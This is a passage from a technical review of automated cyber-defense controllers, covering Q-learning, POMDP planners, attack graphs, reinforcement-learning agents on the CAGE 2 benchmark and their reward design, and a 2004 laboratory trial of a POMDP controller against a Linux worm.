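Iannucci and colleagues acknowledge that their planner requires a perfect model and an attacker who makes no move while the plan runs. They could update the model and plan again after every change, but planning is slow for large systems. Iannucci, Montemaggio and Williams, in *Towards Self-Defense of Non-Stationary Systems*, replaced the planner with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-term reward for taking action a in state s, and corrects it after each attempt:

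Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, and the learning rate α sets how strongly new experience overrides old. The program doesn't need transition probabilities because it learns from the outcomes it observes.

Iannucci and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated web application under a denial-of-service attack, which floods a server with requests. The application's file-transfer program also had a known vulnerability, which the controller could fix with a ten-second patch or a 30-minute update. After 200,000 practice episodes, they changed the system in one of three ways. When they introduced the patch as a new option, the controller began to use it within about ten training steps on average. When they swapped the time and cost figures of the patch and the update, the controller adapted within about 100 episodes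 at most learning rates. The controller took longest to adapt when they removed the patch, because it had rarely tried the update and had a poor estimate of its value.

A hundred episodes take little time in a simulator, but on a real network with one such incident a day they would take more than three months. Learning from scratch took about 60,000 episodes even at the higher learning rates, or 164 years at the same pace. Iannucci and colleagues therefore propose training the controller in a simulator before connecting it to the real system, but their experiments covered only the simulator. In 10 percent of its choices, the controller deliberately took an action other than the best one it knew, so that it would keep learning. This would be risky on a live network, since the controller's options include cutting the power to a server.

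### Attack graphs

All these controllers can see the state. *Optimal Defense Policies for Partially Observable Spreading Processes on Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Miehling, Rasouli and Teneketzis, 2015) models a defender who sees only part of the attacker's progress, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It represents that progress on an attack graph, a map of how an attacker can combine weaknesses to move through a network. The attack spreads through the graph with fixed probabilities, and the attacker does not adapt to the defense.

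*A Dynamic Control Scheme for the Secure Operation of Cyber-physical Systems* (Miehling, 2017) shows a graph with 16 nodes. Each node is a capability, such as control of a certain machine, and each exploit requires some capabilities and provides others. For example, an attacker with capabilities 1 and 2 can use one exploit to gain capability 5. The hidden state is the set of capabilities the attacker has.

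The graph can reduce the number of states because it rules out many combinations. Sixteen capabilities in any combination would give 65,536 states, but if each capability requires the one before it, there are only 17. Four separate chains of four capabilities give 625. The reduction is smaller when there are more independent routes, or when a response can remove an early capability and leave the later ones in place.

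Miehling also limits the defender to switching between a few operating modes, each of which fixes the open ports, the active services and, in a power or water network, the positions of breakers and valves. With 20 on-off settings, five modes would replace about a million combinations. However, the designer has to choose the modes in advance, so the planner can't find a good configuration that the designer left out.

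The graph does not include the probability that each exploit succeeds. *Adaptive Cyber Defense Against Multi-Stage Attacks Using Learning-Based POMDP* (Hu, Zhu and Liu) uses reinforcement learning for the case where the defender knows neither these probabilities nor the damage a successful exploit would do.

### Sampling possible futures

Another way to handle a large POMDP is to plan only for the current situation. Booker and Musman (2020) built a planner that does this in *A Model-Based, Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Automated Cyber Response*. It searches ahead from the current belief, picks a response, reads the sensors and then searches again. They treat the attacker's strategy as fixed, which turns the game in the last section back into a POMDP.

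The planner looks ahead using a simulator called Cyber Security Game, which models networks, machines, user accounts and the work that depends on them. The simulator uses six kinds of effect that an attack can have on a machine or file, such as interrupting a service or modifying data, instead of representing tens of thousands of known vulnerabilities individually.

The search algorithm, called DESPOT, works as follows:

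1. It draws a sample of possible present states from the belief. For each one, it also fixes in advance the random numbers that will decide later chance events, such as whether an exploit succeeds or a sensor raises a false alarm. Each combination is called a scenario.
2. It builds a tree of what could happen next. At each step the tree includes every possible response, but only those sensor readings that occur in at least one scenario.
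3. It calculates an upper and a lower bound on the value of each branch, explores the most promising branches first, and drops those that can't turn out best.
4. When time runs out, it picks the best response it has found so far. Planners that can stop at any moment in this way are called anytime planners.

Sampling makes the search tree much smaller even in Booker and Musman's smallest example. Four machines each have a sensor that reports "good" or "bad", so there are 16 possible readings. The defender has four options: reset either of two intermediate machines, reset everything, or wait. With 16 possible readings for each option, a full tree has 64 branches per step and more than a billion after five steps. A tree sampled from 500 scenarios has at most 512,000 after five steps. As with the particle filter, the sample may not include a rare but serious event.

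The bounds come from knowledge of the problem. In this example, no policy can do better than targeted resets guided by perfect sensors, and the planner can always do at least as well as a policy that resets everything because its sensors are useless. Booker and Musman also let the planner skip periods when the attacker is idle by calculating the expected reward for the whole period at once.

Booker and Musman used the four-machine network mainly to show how complicated good responses can be, computing near-optimal policies with a slower planner that works in advance. In one case, the sensors raised false alarms 10 percent of the time and the attacker was idle in 90 percent of steps. The resulting policy had a long chain of decisions for handling repeated false alarms that might hide a real intrusion. In other cases, the policy had more than 100,000 decision points. They conclude that a person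 in a hurry could not work out such responses, which is probably true. But they did not compare these policies with a simple rule, such as resetting a machine after two alerts, so it is unclear how much the complexity helps.

Their more realistic example is a small business network in which a program combines sales and inventory files from a shared server. The attacker steals a user's password, moves to the server and alters a file. The sensors miss the theft but detect the move. The planner restored the server, which prevented the damage but left the attacker free to return with the same password. When Booker and Musman added the option of disabling the user's account, the planner chose that instead, which stopped the attack completely. The example shows that the planner can distinguish a lasting remedy from a temporary one, but it can choose only from the responses that people have entered.

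### Where the cost figures come from

In the four-machine example, the defender gains 10 points for each step in which no target has fallen. It loses 30 for resetting one machine, 50 for resetting all of them and 800 if a target falls. Booker and Musman write that they chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily", but the values largely determine when the defender should act. Leaving aside the points from later steps, resetting one machine is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing a target by more than 3.75 percentage points. If the penalty for losing a target were 200 points, the reset would have to lower that chance by more than 15 percentage points.

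Booker and Musman regard such numbers as a way for operators to tell the planner what matters to them, and argue that this makes it a dependable partner. But an operator may know that a corrupted sales file is worse than a server reset without knowing whether it is ten or a hundred times worse, and the planner will calculate precisely with either figure.

Other designers ask for less precise judgments. In the scope-based planner, administrators rate the importance of each server, process or file from 0 to 10, and the planner multiplies the penalty for any action by the highest rating among the things it affects. This discourages actions that interrupt an important database, but the rating does not measure the harm of leaving an intruder there. By contrast, according to Iannucci and Abdelwahed, Miehling and colleagues' attack-graph model always assumes that a partial shutdown is better than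 letting an attacker keep partial control, which may be wrong for a hospital or a power station.

In *The use of partially observable Markov decision processes*, McAbee, Tummala and McEachen study moving target defense and express the penalty for each configuration change in seconds of downtime, which an operator can measure. They can also calculate some of the probabilities. For example, a defense that picks one of ten configurations at random has a 0.1 probability of picking the current one again and failing to disrupt the attacker.

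The harm done by a successful attack is harder to measure. McAbee and colleagues set it to ν times the cost of the most expensive defense, and let the defender choose ν. At ν = 0, the best policy always uses the cheapest option. At very high values, it always uses the most expensive one, even when no attack is close to succeeding. They advise finding the values at which the policy changes and choosing a value between them, so that the defender saves the most expensive defenses for attacks that are about to succeed. In a simulated example, this approach suppressed more than 99 percent of attacks and kept the system available more than 94 percent of the time, even when the IDS identified the phase of the attack correctly only 74 percent of the time.

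This is a practical way to choose a number, but it reverses the usual reasoning. The defender picks a figure for the harm an attack would do because it produces a sensible-looking policy, rather than deriving the policy from the harm. The model then adds consistency across many situations, but the defender still makes the basic judgment about how cautious to be.

Designers can also check how much a model's uncertain numbers matter. In *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Designing Cyber Resilient Systems*, Mehta, Rowe and colleagues model a server behind an IDS that can inspect each incoming message or let it pass. Inspection catches some malicious messages, but while the IDS is busy it drops other messages, including harmless ones. The controller can also reset the server. They vary the quantities an attacker can influence, such as the share of malicious messages, and call a design resilient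 if the value of its best policy stays stable.

The measure uses the best policy for each set of values, so it shows how well a defender could do after learning about the change. A defender who doesn't know that the share of malicious messages has doubled will continue with the old policy. To estimate how much worse that defender does, a designer has to keep the old policy and change only the simulated system.

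## Simulation experiments with learned policies: what reinforcement learning adds and hides

The planners in the last section need someone to write down what each response does and how likely each outcome is. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs only a simulator. A program, usually called an agent, defends a simulated network thousands of times and shifts its policy toward the responses that led to better total scores. This works without a list of transition probabilities, and on networks far too large for an exact planner. But the simulator's programmers still choose the attacker, the detector, the costs and the odds of every event.

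### How the assumptions move into code

The Q-learning controller in the last section kept a table with an entry for every state and action. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that such tables do not generalize to states the controller has never visited and become unmanageable as the number of states grows. Deep RL replaces the table with a neural network, which takes the latest observation as input and gives a probability for each response.

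Most of the agents in this section learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO). After each batch of practice episodes, PPO changes the network to increase

E[ min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

Here ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A is how much better the outcome after that action was than the agent predicted. The clip function keeps ρ within the stated range. With ε = 0.2, raising a successful action's probability by more than a fifth in one update doesn't increase the objective any further, so a few lucky episodes can't overturn the policy.

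The formula contains no attack rates or detection rates, so anyone who wants them has to read the simulator's code. Hammar, Dhir and Stadler did this for CAGE 2, the most popular benchmark for learned defenders, in *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024), as did Le and Stadler in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025). Both groups rebuilt the benchmark as a POMDP. Some of the rules they found are hard to guess. For example, the defender always moves before the attacker, and an attacker who gains full control of certain machines automatically learns of a particular machine elsewhere in the network.

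The two reconstructions also penalize the defender differently, although Stadler worked on both. In Le and Stadler's version, the defender loses points for every machine on which the attacker has at least ordinary user access. In the version by Hammar and colleagues, the defender loses points only once the attacker has full administrator access.

### The CAGE 2 network and its scoring

CAGE, short for Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation, is a series of challenges that run on the CybORG simulator. The CAGE 2 network has 13 machines: five in a user subnet, four in an enterprise subnet (one of them the defender's own), and four in an operational subnet, including the critical server. The attacker discovers machines, scans one for weaknesses, exploits a weakness to get in, gains administrator access, and moves on to another machine. When the attacker reaches the critical server, it interrupts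 the server's operation.

The simulated attacker follows one of two scripts. "B-line" uses knowledge of the network layout to go directly to the critical server, while "Meander" tries to take over each machine it finds on the way.

In each step, the defender can do nothing or take one of four actions on one machine. It can analyze the machine for signs of an intruder, start a decoy service that wastes the attacker's exploits, remove malware, or restore the machine to a clean state. Removal works only against an intruder with user access. Restoring works against any intruder but also deletes the decoys. An episode lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the score is the total of these penalties, as Le and Stadler list them:

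| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Attacker holds a user machine, per step | −0.1 |
| Attacker holds an enterprise or operational machine, per step | −1 |
| Attacker interrupts the critical server, per step | −10 |
| Defender restores any machine | −1 |
| Any other defender action | 0 |

### What the reward makes worth doing

A perfect score is zero, and restoring a machine loses points. Restoring an enterprise server makes up for that loss after one step. Restoring a user machine, considered alone, does so only if it keeps the attacker out for more than ten steps. Restoring a user machine in the last ten steps of an episode therefore never improves the score, unless the attacker could use that machine to reach something more valuable before the end. This end-of-episode effect would not arise in a real network, which runs without a fixed end.

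Restoring a machine interrupts its service for one step. The defender loses 1 point for restoring either the critical server or an office computer, but 10 points for each step in which the attacker interrupts the critical server. A defender could therefore keep the critical server permanently offline by restoring it in every step, and lose only a tenth of the points it would lose if the attacker caused the same outage, even though the effect on the server's users is the same.

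The scoring has no separate penalty for stolen data. If an attacker holds an enterprise server for three steps, the defender loses 3 points, whether the attacker copies a customer database in that time or does nothing.

Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, show that a trained agent can fail to protect assets that its reward leaves out. They used a version of CAGE 2 from *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* that includes a login server, a database server and a web server, and removed all three from the score. They measured damage to these servers on a separate index that combines losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. An agent trained with PPO defended the operational server and scored far better than a defender that only watched, but both had a damage index of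 0.61. The trained agent had not learned to protect the three servers, because its score did not depend on them.

### Learned policies compared with a planner

CARDIFF, the highest-ranked entry on the CAGE 2 leaderboard, combines PPO with a hierarchy of policies. It lost an average of 13.76 points over 100 steps against the B-line attacker, so it restored machines fewer than 14 times per episode on average.

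Le and Stadler's own method, BF-PPO, adds an estimate of the hidden state. There are about 10³⁹ possible states, so it uses a particle filter, which runs the simulator one step forward from each sampled state and keeps the results that match the defender's observation. The method then picks one surviving state at random and gives it to the neural network as if it were certain, so the network gets no information about how uncertain the estimate is. If a machine is compromised in a tenth of the surviving states, the network treats it as compromised about one time in ten.

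Hammar and colleagues built a planner instead, called C-POMCP. It needs no training, but it does need a simulator while it is running. In each step it does the following:

1. It estimates the hidden state with a particle filter of 1,000 particles.
2. It uses a causal graph, a map of which variables can affect which others, to discard responses that cannot help. For example, it won't start a decoy that is already running or restore a machine that the estimate shows as clean.
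3. It simulates possible futures from the remaining responses and picks the response with the best average result.

In the third step, the planner has to divide its time between promising branches and neglected ones. It follows the branch with the highest value of

Ĵ + c · √( ln N_parent ÷ N )

where Ĵ is the branch's average total so far, N is the number of times the planner has tried it, N_parent is the number of visits to the point where it splits off, and c sets how strongly the planner favors branches it has rarely tried. Discarding useless responses shrank the search tree by 90 to 95 percent.

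| Method | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| CARDIFF, leaderboard | −13.76 | −16.60 |
| CARDIFF, rerun by Hammar and colleagues | −13.69 | −17.16 |
| BF-PPO | −12.82 | −11.56 |
| C-POMCP, 30 seconds per decision | −13.32 | −16.05 |
| The same planner without the causal graph | −29.51 | −44.27 |

All scores are averages over 100-step episodes. Against B-line, the scores of the top three methods differ by less than the penalty for one restore. Using the causal graph made a much larger difference than choosing between learning and planning.

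BF-PPO's lead against Meander is larger, but Le and Stadler trained a separate policy for each attacker, and the particle filter runs the attacker's script. The defense was therefore built with knowledge of which attacker it would face and how that attacker would behave.

Hammar and colleagues prove that C-POMCP's strategy is optimal given unlimited search time, unlimited particles and an exact method for discarding responses. They also prove that the exact method is PSPACE-hard, so they use an approximation, which is exact if the planner's starting strategy is already optimal. In the experiments, the starting strategy was to do nothing, so the guarantee doesn't cover the version they tested. BF-PPO's better score suggests that C-POMCP was some way from the best policy against Meander, and raising C-POMCP's search time from five seconds to 30 hardly helped.

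C-POMCP needs no training, but it takes much longer than CARDIFF to make each decision. CARDIFF needed 2,000 minutes of training and then made each decision in a ten-thousandth of a second. At 15 seconds per decision, C-POMCP spends 25 minutes on a 100-step episode, so after 80 episodes it has used as much computing time as CARDIFF's training.

When Hammar and colleagues rearranged the user and enterprise subnets at random before each episode, CARDIFF's average score fell from about −14 to −429, because its policy was fitted to one particular network. A defender would lose roughly that many points if the attacker kept the critical server down for two-fifths of the episode.

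C-POMCP still scored −13.32, with the same standard deviation as on the original network, as one would expect if its simulator always had the new layout. The result shows that an up-to-date model helps, not that C-POMCP can cope with unknown changes. C-POMCP might also fail if an operator's network map were out of date.

### Changing priorities on larger networks

Mujtaba and colleagues wanted an agent to protect the three servers that the standard score ignored, and compared two ways of doing it. The usual way is reward shaping, which adds a bonus during training:

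reward = standard reward + λ · bonus

The bonus is 1 when the agent's action protects the chosen property, such as availability, and 0 otherwise. The alternative leaves the trained policy alone and mixes it with a second policy while the system runs:

π = (1 − α) · π_RL + α · π_align

The second policy, π_align, is not learned. It scores each action by its immediate benefit to the critical servers and favors the highest-scoring actions. The operator can change priorities by changing α, without retraining. An adaptive version sets α to 1 when it detects damage to a critical server and to 0 otherwise.

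They ran the comparison on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 machines, against an attacker who wandered through the network looking for the critical servers. These are the results when the aim was to protect availability:

| Defender | Share of protective actions, 16 machines | Share of protective actions, 61 machines | Damage index, 61 machines | Standard score, 61 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only watches | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | −9,248 |
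| Standard training | 0 | 0 | 0.61 | −2,358 |
| Reward shaping, λ = 3 | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.61 | −2,938 |
| Mixing, α = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | −47,764 |
| Adaptive mixing | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.08 | −17,074 |

Reward shaping worked on the small network but failed on the largest. The researchers suspect that the bonus became too rare or too weak a signal as the number of possible actions grew from 178 to 673. They tried values of λ from 0.5 to 3 on every network. On the largest, agents trained with λ = 1.5 took almost no protective actions either.

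The steady share of protective actions under mixing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the hand-written policy, which makes every decision at α = 1, chooses actions by much the same criterion that the measure uses to count them. The damage index is more informative, and it shows that the benefit depended on the aim. When the aim was confidentiality, reward shaping reduced damage on the largest network to 0.35, almost as low as adaptive mixing (0.32), although reward shaping's share of protective actions had fallen to 0.06. When the aim was integrity, no method reduced the combined damage.

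When the aim was availability, adaptive mixing scored almost twice as badly on the standard measure as a defender that only watched, and full mixing scored five times as badly. One possible reason is that an attacker driven off the three ignored types of server spends more time on machines that count.

The reported loss of 47,764 points is larger than the reward formula printed by Mujtaba and colleagues allows. Under that formula, a defender could lose at most about 36,000 points in a 500-step episode, even if all 61 machines counted as servers and the attacker held every one throughout. The discrepancy suggests that the code counts something the formula does not, perhaps interruptions on several machines at once.

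The study trained a new agent for each network size, so it doesn't show whether a policy learned on 16 machines would work on 61. It did test agents against attackers they had not faced in training, who went directly for the critical servers. In that test, reward shaping with λ = 3 did best on the smallest network, with a damage index of 0.01 or less, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for adaptive mixing.

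### Adding milder responses

If a defender's only strong response is to disconnect a machine, it has to choose between doing too little and doing too much. *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Godin and colleagues, 2026) adds milder options from zero trust, a security approach that trusts no user or machine by default and verifies every access request anew. The agent can prompt a user to log in again, withdraw a machine's access rights, or restrict incoming connections while leaving approved ones open. In hierarchical RL, one policy picks a broad goal, in this case which subnet to defend, and a second picks the action.

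One study compared four defenders on the Cyberwheel simulator, using a network of 15 machines: a fixed rule, an ordinary deep reinforcement learning agent, a hierarchical agent with conventional responses, and a hierarchical agent that also had zero-trust responses. The ordinary agent was not significantly better than the fixed rule at stopping attacks. The hierarchical agent with conventional responses stopped more attacks, mainly by isolating machines, but caused more than twice as much disruption as the ordinary agent. The hierarchical agent with zero-trust responses let fewer attacks through than the one without them and caused only 28 percent as much disruption.

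Much of that last figure depends on the penalties that Lee and colleagues assigned to the responses. Cyberwheel does not show whether legitimate users can still work, so they assigned a high penalty to isolating a machine, a medium one to withdrawing access, and a low one to restricting connections. An agent trained to avoid high penalties will favor the responses with low ones. Security staff who reviewed the work found the penalties reasonable but warned that the ordinary agent's heavy use of decoys might reflect the penalty assigned to a decoy.

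A second experiment used CAGE 4, in which several agents each defend one region of a network and the simulator does record failed user activity. The zero-trust responses again improved security, but disruption was about the same as for the hierarchical agent without them. Disruption fell only in the first experiment, where the researchers themselves had assigned a disruption value to each response.

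Lee and colleagues conclude that the joint gain requires both the hierarchy and the new zero-trust responses. Their comparison can't establish this, because it doesn't include an agent that has the new responses but not the hierarchy. The new responses might account for most of the gain on their own.

Without retraining, the zero-trust agent also lost less than the others when the attacker searched the network in a different order. Networks of 100 and 1,010 machines gave similar rankings, but the agents trained afresh at each size, as in the study by Mujtaba and colleagues.

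### Faults that recur

Weaknesses like these are common. McFadden and colleagues checked 66 papers on deep RL for security against a list of 11 pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper and gave it the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases. Every paper had at least two pitfalls, and the average was 5.8. Only 27 papers fully specified the decision problem their agent was solving, and 23 modeled the security task at least partly incorrectly. Only seven of the 66 papers concern autonomous network defense, so these figures describe the wider field.

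In *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) argue that learning algorithms are no longer the main obstacle and that the harder task is turning a real defense problem into a suitable simulation. Their advice comes from a workshop of 25 specialists and is expert judgment rather than a new experiment. Four of the paper's authors also worked on the survey.

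Researchers often test an agent on the network where it trained, and simulators encourage this when their network layouts are hard to change. Cyberwheel's developers had this complaint, among others, about CAGE 2, which they tried to extend before building their own simulator. A test on the same layout can't distinguish a policy that has learned to defend networks from one that has memorized where the critical server is.

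Fixed attackers raise a similar problem. Hicks and colleagues accept them for early debugging but recommend attackers who vary, switch strategies or learn alongside the defender. Short episodes add to the problem because a 100-step game cannot include an intruder who waits for months before acting. Le and Stadler suggest reversing their method to compute the best attacker against a given defender, which would measure how much a learned policy loses to an attacker who has studied it.

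Some simulators also give the defender information that no real sensor could provide, which Hicks and colleagues call "magic" observations. In Le and Stadler's reconstruction of CAGE 2, the defender sees every scan, and analyzing a machine always reveals whether an intruder is there. The IDS can miss an exploit but never raises a false alarm, so a single alert proves an attack, unlike in the earlier examples. An agent trained this way has no reason to learn to wait for a second one. The reconstruction by Hammar and colleagues does let ordinary client activity affect the readings. Cyberwheel avoids the problem by building observations from the output of detectors.

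The penalty for disruption is the hardest value to set correctly, because a mistake produces no visible error. McFadden and colleagues note that, with a badly chosen reward, a defender that locks every account could score well and be useless. Hicks and colleagues recommend simple rewards tied to a few clear goals, simulated users whose work the defender can interrupt, and reports of what happened on the network as well as the score. For CAGE 2, such a report could include the number of minutes each server was unavailable, whether the attacker or the defender caused the outage.

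### Why researchers still simulate

The main reply to these criticisms is that only simulation gives an agent enough practice. One of Le and Stadler's training runs used 40,000 episodes of 100 steps. If each step took 30 seconds on a real network, a single run would last almost four years. The network would have to be under attack the whole time and fully reset every 50 minutes. The agent would also spend much of that time making mistakes on machines that people need.

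Hammar and colleagues prove that, in their model of CAGE 2, a defender cannot determine the effects of its responses from the data it can observe alone. Two networks can produce identical logs and still react differently when the defender restores a server. To learn how its own network will react, the defender needs either a correct model or an experiment.

This is a good reason to train in simulators, but a weaker reason to trust the scores. Running more episodes reduces random error but doesn't correct errors in the simulator. Failure in a simulator is therefore more informative than success, which shows only that a policy can handle the changes its testers thought of. For example, a policy that fails when someone rearranges two subnets is unfit for a network that changes every week. Hicks and colleagues advise developers to start with a small simulation and check its observations, actions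 and outcomes against real software before expanding it. A few groups have made such checks on emulated networks.

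## A laboratory trial on one web server: the 2004 autonomic defense system

The scores in the last section came from simulators, but some twenty years earlier Kreidl and Frazier had tested a POMDP controller on real software during live attacks. They built it between 2000 and 2002 at ALPHATECH, a research consulting firm, with funding from the US Navy. Kreidl recalls in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) that the controller was meant to protect web servers from automated "zero-day" worms, which exploit weaknesses that defenders don't yet know about.

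### The server, the worm and the sensors

Kreidl and Frazier connected several desktop computers running Red Hat Linux 6.2 and made one of them the web server. The others were clients that requested pages at random, while scripts on the server imitated ordinary users. Any client could also launch a variation of Ramen, a real worm that broke into Linux machines. The researchers could produce six versions of the attack by pairing one of two port scanners with one of three exploits, and they could add random delays between its steps. A clean-up script then undid the damage, so they could repeat the attack many times.

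The sensors were part of CylantSecure, a commercial anomaly detector. It compares the machine's current activity with a profile of normal operation, not with a list of known attacks, and reports the difference as a number called a distance. It produced three streams of distances, one each for processes, network connections and the rest of the operating system's core. Every 0.2 seconds, the controller averaged the latest distances in each stream and counted an average as an alert if it exceeded a threshold.

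The controller ran on the server it protected. A successful exploit gave the worm administrator access, so it could have shut down the controller, but its script included no step to do so.

### Attack steps as states

The model has one state for each step of the worm's attack and one for normal operation. Frazier and Kreidl (2008), in *Control systems and methods using a partially-observable Markov decision process (PO-MDP)*, their patent on the system, also list other countermeasures that a fuller version could use:

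| State | What the worm does | Intended response | Other possible countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Nothing | Wait | None |
| A1 | Scans for a weakness | Wait, with adjusted alert thresholds | Ignore the suspicious address |
| A2 | Breaks in | Kill a process | Block the port |
| A3 | Downloads its payload | Kill a process | Block access to the disk |
| A4 | Installs the payload | Kill a process | Delete the payload |
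| F | Attacks other machines | Call for recovery | None |

The controller's belief covered the worm's progress but did not identify which process belonged to the worm. When the controller decided to kill a process, it chose the one the sensors had most recently reported as anomalous, or waited if they had reported none. It could therefore kill the wrong process even when its belief about the attack was correct.

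### Counted probabilities and one guess

Kreidl and Frazier estimated the model's probabilities by counting, using recordings of at least one normal run of about twenty minutes and many attack runs of a couple of minutes each. During the attack runs, the script labeled the beginning and end of every step, so the researchers could match each sensor reading to the true state. The controller never saw these labels. If the worm spends an average of two seconds scanning, for example, it spends ten stages of 0.2 seconds in that state, so the probability of moving on is about 0.1 per stage.

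They collected these data on the server itself, with the sensors already installed. Sensors built into an operating system change how it behaves, so error rates measured elsewhere may not apply. The effect of a kill was harder to label, since the attack script did not automatically record whether a kill had ended the attack.

Because the attacks were staged, the researchers could not count them to estimate how likely an attack was to begin. They instead set the probability to one in a million per stage, or about one attack every 2.3 days. Attacks in the trial began after seconds or minutes, but the controller still recognized them despite the poor guess. Kreidl and Frazier explain that the guess matters less when the sensors distinguish attacks clearly.

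Frequent readings also help. If the alerts are independent, six in a row from the detector in the earlier examples would raise the belief from one in a million to 77 percent, and a tenfold error in the initial guess again changes the number of alerts needed by about one. With a reading every 0.2 seconds, that is a difference of only about 0.2 seconds.

### A policy set by hand

The controller updated its belief with the formula from the first section, but its response policy did not come from solving the POMDP. Kreidl and Frazier left approximate solutions for later work and instead wrote a rule with three thresholds, choosing the values by hand:

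1. Wait while the probability of normal operation is above 50 percent.
2. Otherwise, keep waiting, with adjusted alert thresholds, if the scan accounts for more than 90 percent of the probability of an attack.
3. Otherwise, compare the probability of failure with the combined probability of the break-in, download and installation. Kill a process if these three steps account for more than 90 percent of the total, and call for recovery if they don't.

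This rule can trigger a kill on weak evidence. A 5 percent belief in the break-in is enough if the belief in normal operation is just under 50 percent and the belief in a scan is about 45 percent.

The researchers also assigned penalty points, but only to score the runs. According to Frazier and Kreidl, a stage without the right response added 10 points during the scan or break-in, 100 during the download or installation, and 1,000 once the server was attacking others. A false call for recovery also added 1,000 points, a wrong kill 50, and an appropriate kill 20.

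On this scale, one wrong kill matters little, but frequent ones add up because attacks are rare. A controller that made one wrong kill a minute would make about 3,300 between attacks, at the guessed attack rate. Together, they would count as much as letting the worm attack other machines for 33 seconds.

### What happened when the worm attacked

Kreidl and Frazier first let the worm run unopposed while the controller only updated its belief. The scan lasted about two seconds and the break-in about ten. To measure the estimator's accuracy, they compared each belief b with the true state x:

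error = ‖b − eₓ‖ ÷ √2

Here eₓ is the belief that puts 100 percent on the true state, and the bars denote ordinary geometric distance. The error ranges from 0, for a belief that is certain and right, to 1, for one that is certain and wrong. A belief that puts 80 percent on the true state and 20 percent on one other state has an error of 0.2. The average error in this run stayed relatively low, and the estimator identified most of the key steps.

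The researchers then replayed the recorded readings with the response rule switched on. The controller chose to kill processes during the appropriate steps and requested recovery a few seconds after the server began attacking others. A replay tests only whether the controller chooses sensible responses, because those responses cannot affect the recorded worm.

In a live run against the same version of the worm, the controller stopped the attack before the worm had finished breaking in. It also killed a legitimate process while the worm was still scanning, because an unusually dense series of alerts had caused the estimator to give a wrong result. It later detected that the server had returned to normal.

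Another live run used a version of the worm that was not in the training data. The training attacks had exploited wu-ftpd, a file-transfer program, while this one exploited named, a program that answers DNS queries. It broke in faster, took longer to download and install its payload, and seemed to set off fewer process alerts. The estimator was less accurate in a replay of this attack, but in the live run the controller cut off the worm's access as soon as the break-in was complete.

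Kreidl and Frazier compared the POMDP controller with a rule-based one that used the same sensors and responses. The rule-based controller assumed an attack after any alert, killed a process as soon as the sensors identified one, and then assumed that the attack was over. Both controllers stopped the worm. In the three minutes of normal operation before the attack, the rule-based controller targeted three legitimate processes, while the POMDP controller targeted none.

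Kreidl and Frazier report that their controller responded in less than a second. That is fast enough to interrupt a ten-second break-in, and faster than any administrator could respond.

### How much these runs can show

Each result comes from a single run, and Kreidl and Frazier state that measuring the benefit with statistical significance would take more experiments. The runs show that the controller can work but give little evidence of how often it does. It stopped the worm in all three live runs they describe, but a controller that fails against 30% of attacks would still stop three in a row about a third of the time.

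Three minutes without killing a legitimate process is also weak evidence. A controller that made this mistake every ten minutes on average would get through three minutes without a mistake about 74 percent of the time, but would make 144 mistakes a day. If both controllers made mistakes independently and at the same rate, there would be a one-in-eight chance that the rule-based one made all three mistakes.

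The comparison also put the rule-based controller at a disadvantage. For normal operation, Kreidl and Frazier set the alert thresholds as if all states were equally likely. With five attack states and one normal state, this implies that the server is under attack five-sixths of the time, so the sensors raise alerts readily. That is acceptable for an estimator that combines many alerts, but not for a controller that acts on each one. A fairer comparison would have given the rule-based controller higher thresholds, or required several alerts in a row before it acted. Without such a test, the trial shows that remembering past alerts helps, but not that doing so requires a POMDP.

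The training data and all the reported runs used the low workload, so the trial covered only six of the model's eighteen states. The readings would also change on a busier server. The average time between sensor reports ranged from 10 milliseconds to one second across the workloads. At 10 milliseconds, a 0.2-second average combines about 20 reports, so it fluctuates much less than an average based on a single report. A threshold chosen on a quiet server may therefore be wrong for a busy one.

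The unfamiliar worm used the same scanner as the training version and went through the same steps in the same order, so the model still had the right states. The trial did not include an intruder who skipped the scan, waited for a day or reacted to the controller's kills. Kreidl and Frazier planned later tests with heavier loads and with more intelligent or persistent attacks.

### The three stated assumptions

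Kreidl and Frazier list three assumptions that must hold for the controller's calculations to be exact, and they expect real systems to violate at least two.

They write that the probabilities are never strictly constant, but that the controller may still perform well if they change slowly over many stages. At five stages a second, a change that takes an hour is spread over 18,000 stages. A sudden rush of visitors is harder to handle, so the full design includes the workload in the state. The trial avoided the problem by keeping the workload constant.

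They also acknowledge that readings are usually not independent, either over time or between sensors. The patent lists six possible readings, one quiet and one alerting for each of the three streams, instead of the eight combinations the streams can produce together. This suggests that the estimator processed each stream separately, in which case it could not represent links between them.

Taking readings so often makes this assumption harder to satisfy. A harmless program that looks unusual for 1.2 seconds can produce six alerts in a row, enough in the earlier example to raise the belief from one in a million to 77 percent. The dense alerts behind the wrong kill may have arisen this way, although Kreidl and Frazier do not say so. They suggest filtering related readings before the belief update, which would add computation to every stage. Kreidl later pointed out that such bursts can be informative,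 since some attack steps cause them, but a model with fixed stages ignores their timing.

The third assumption, negligible delay, is plausible for killing a process but not for recovery, since a five-minute repair lasts 1,500 stages. The trial did not test this delay because its recovery response only displayed a message. If delays are significant, the transition probabilities must also depend on time, which again requires more computation.

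### Belief tracking without a best response

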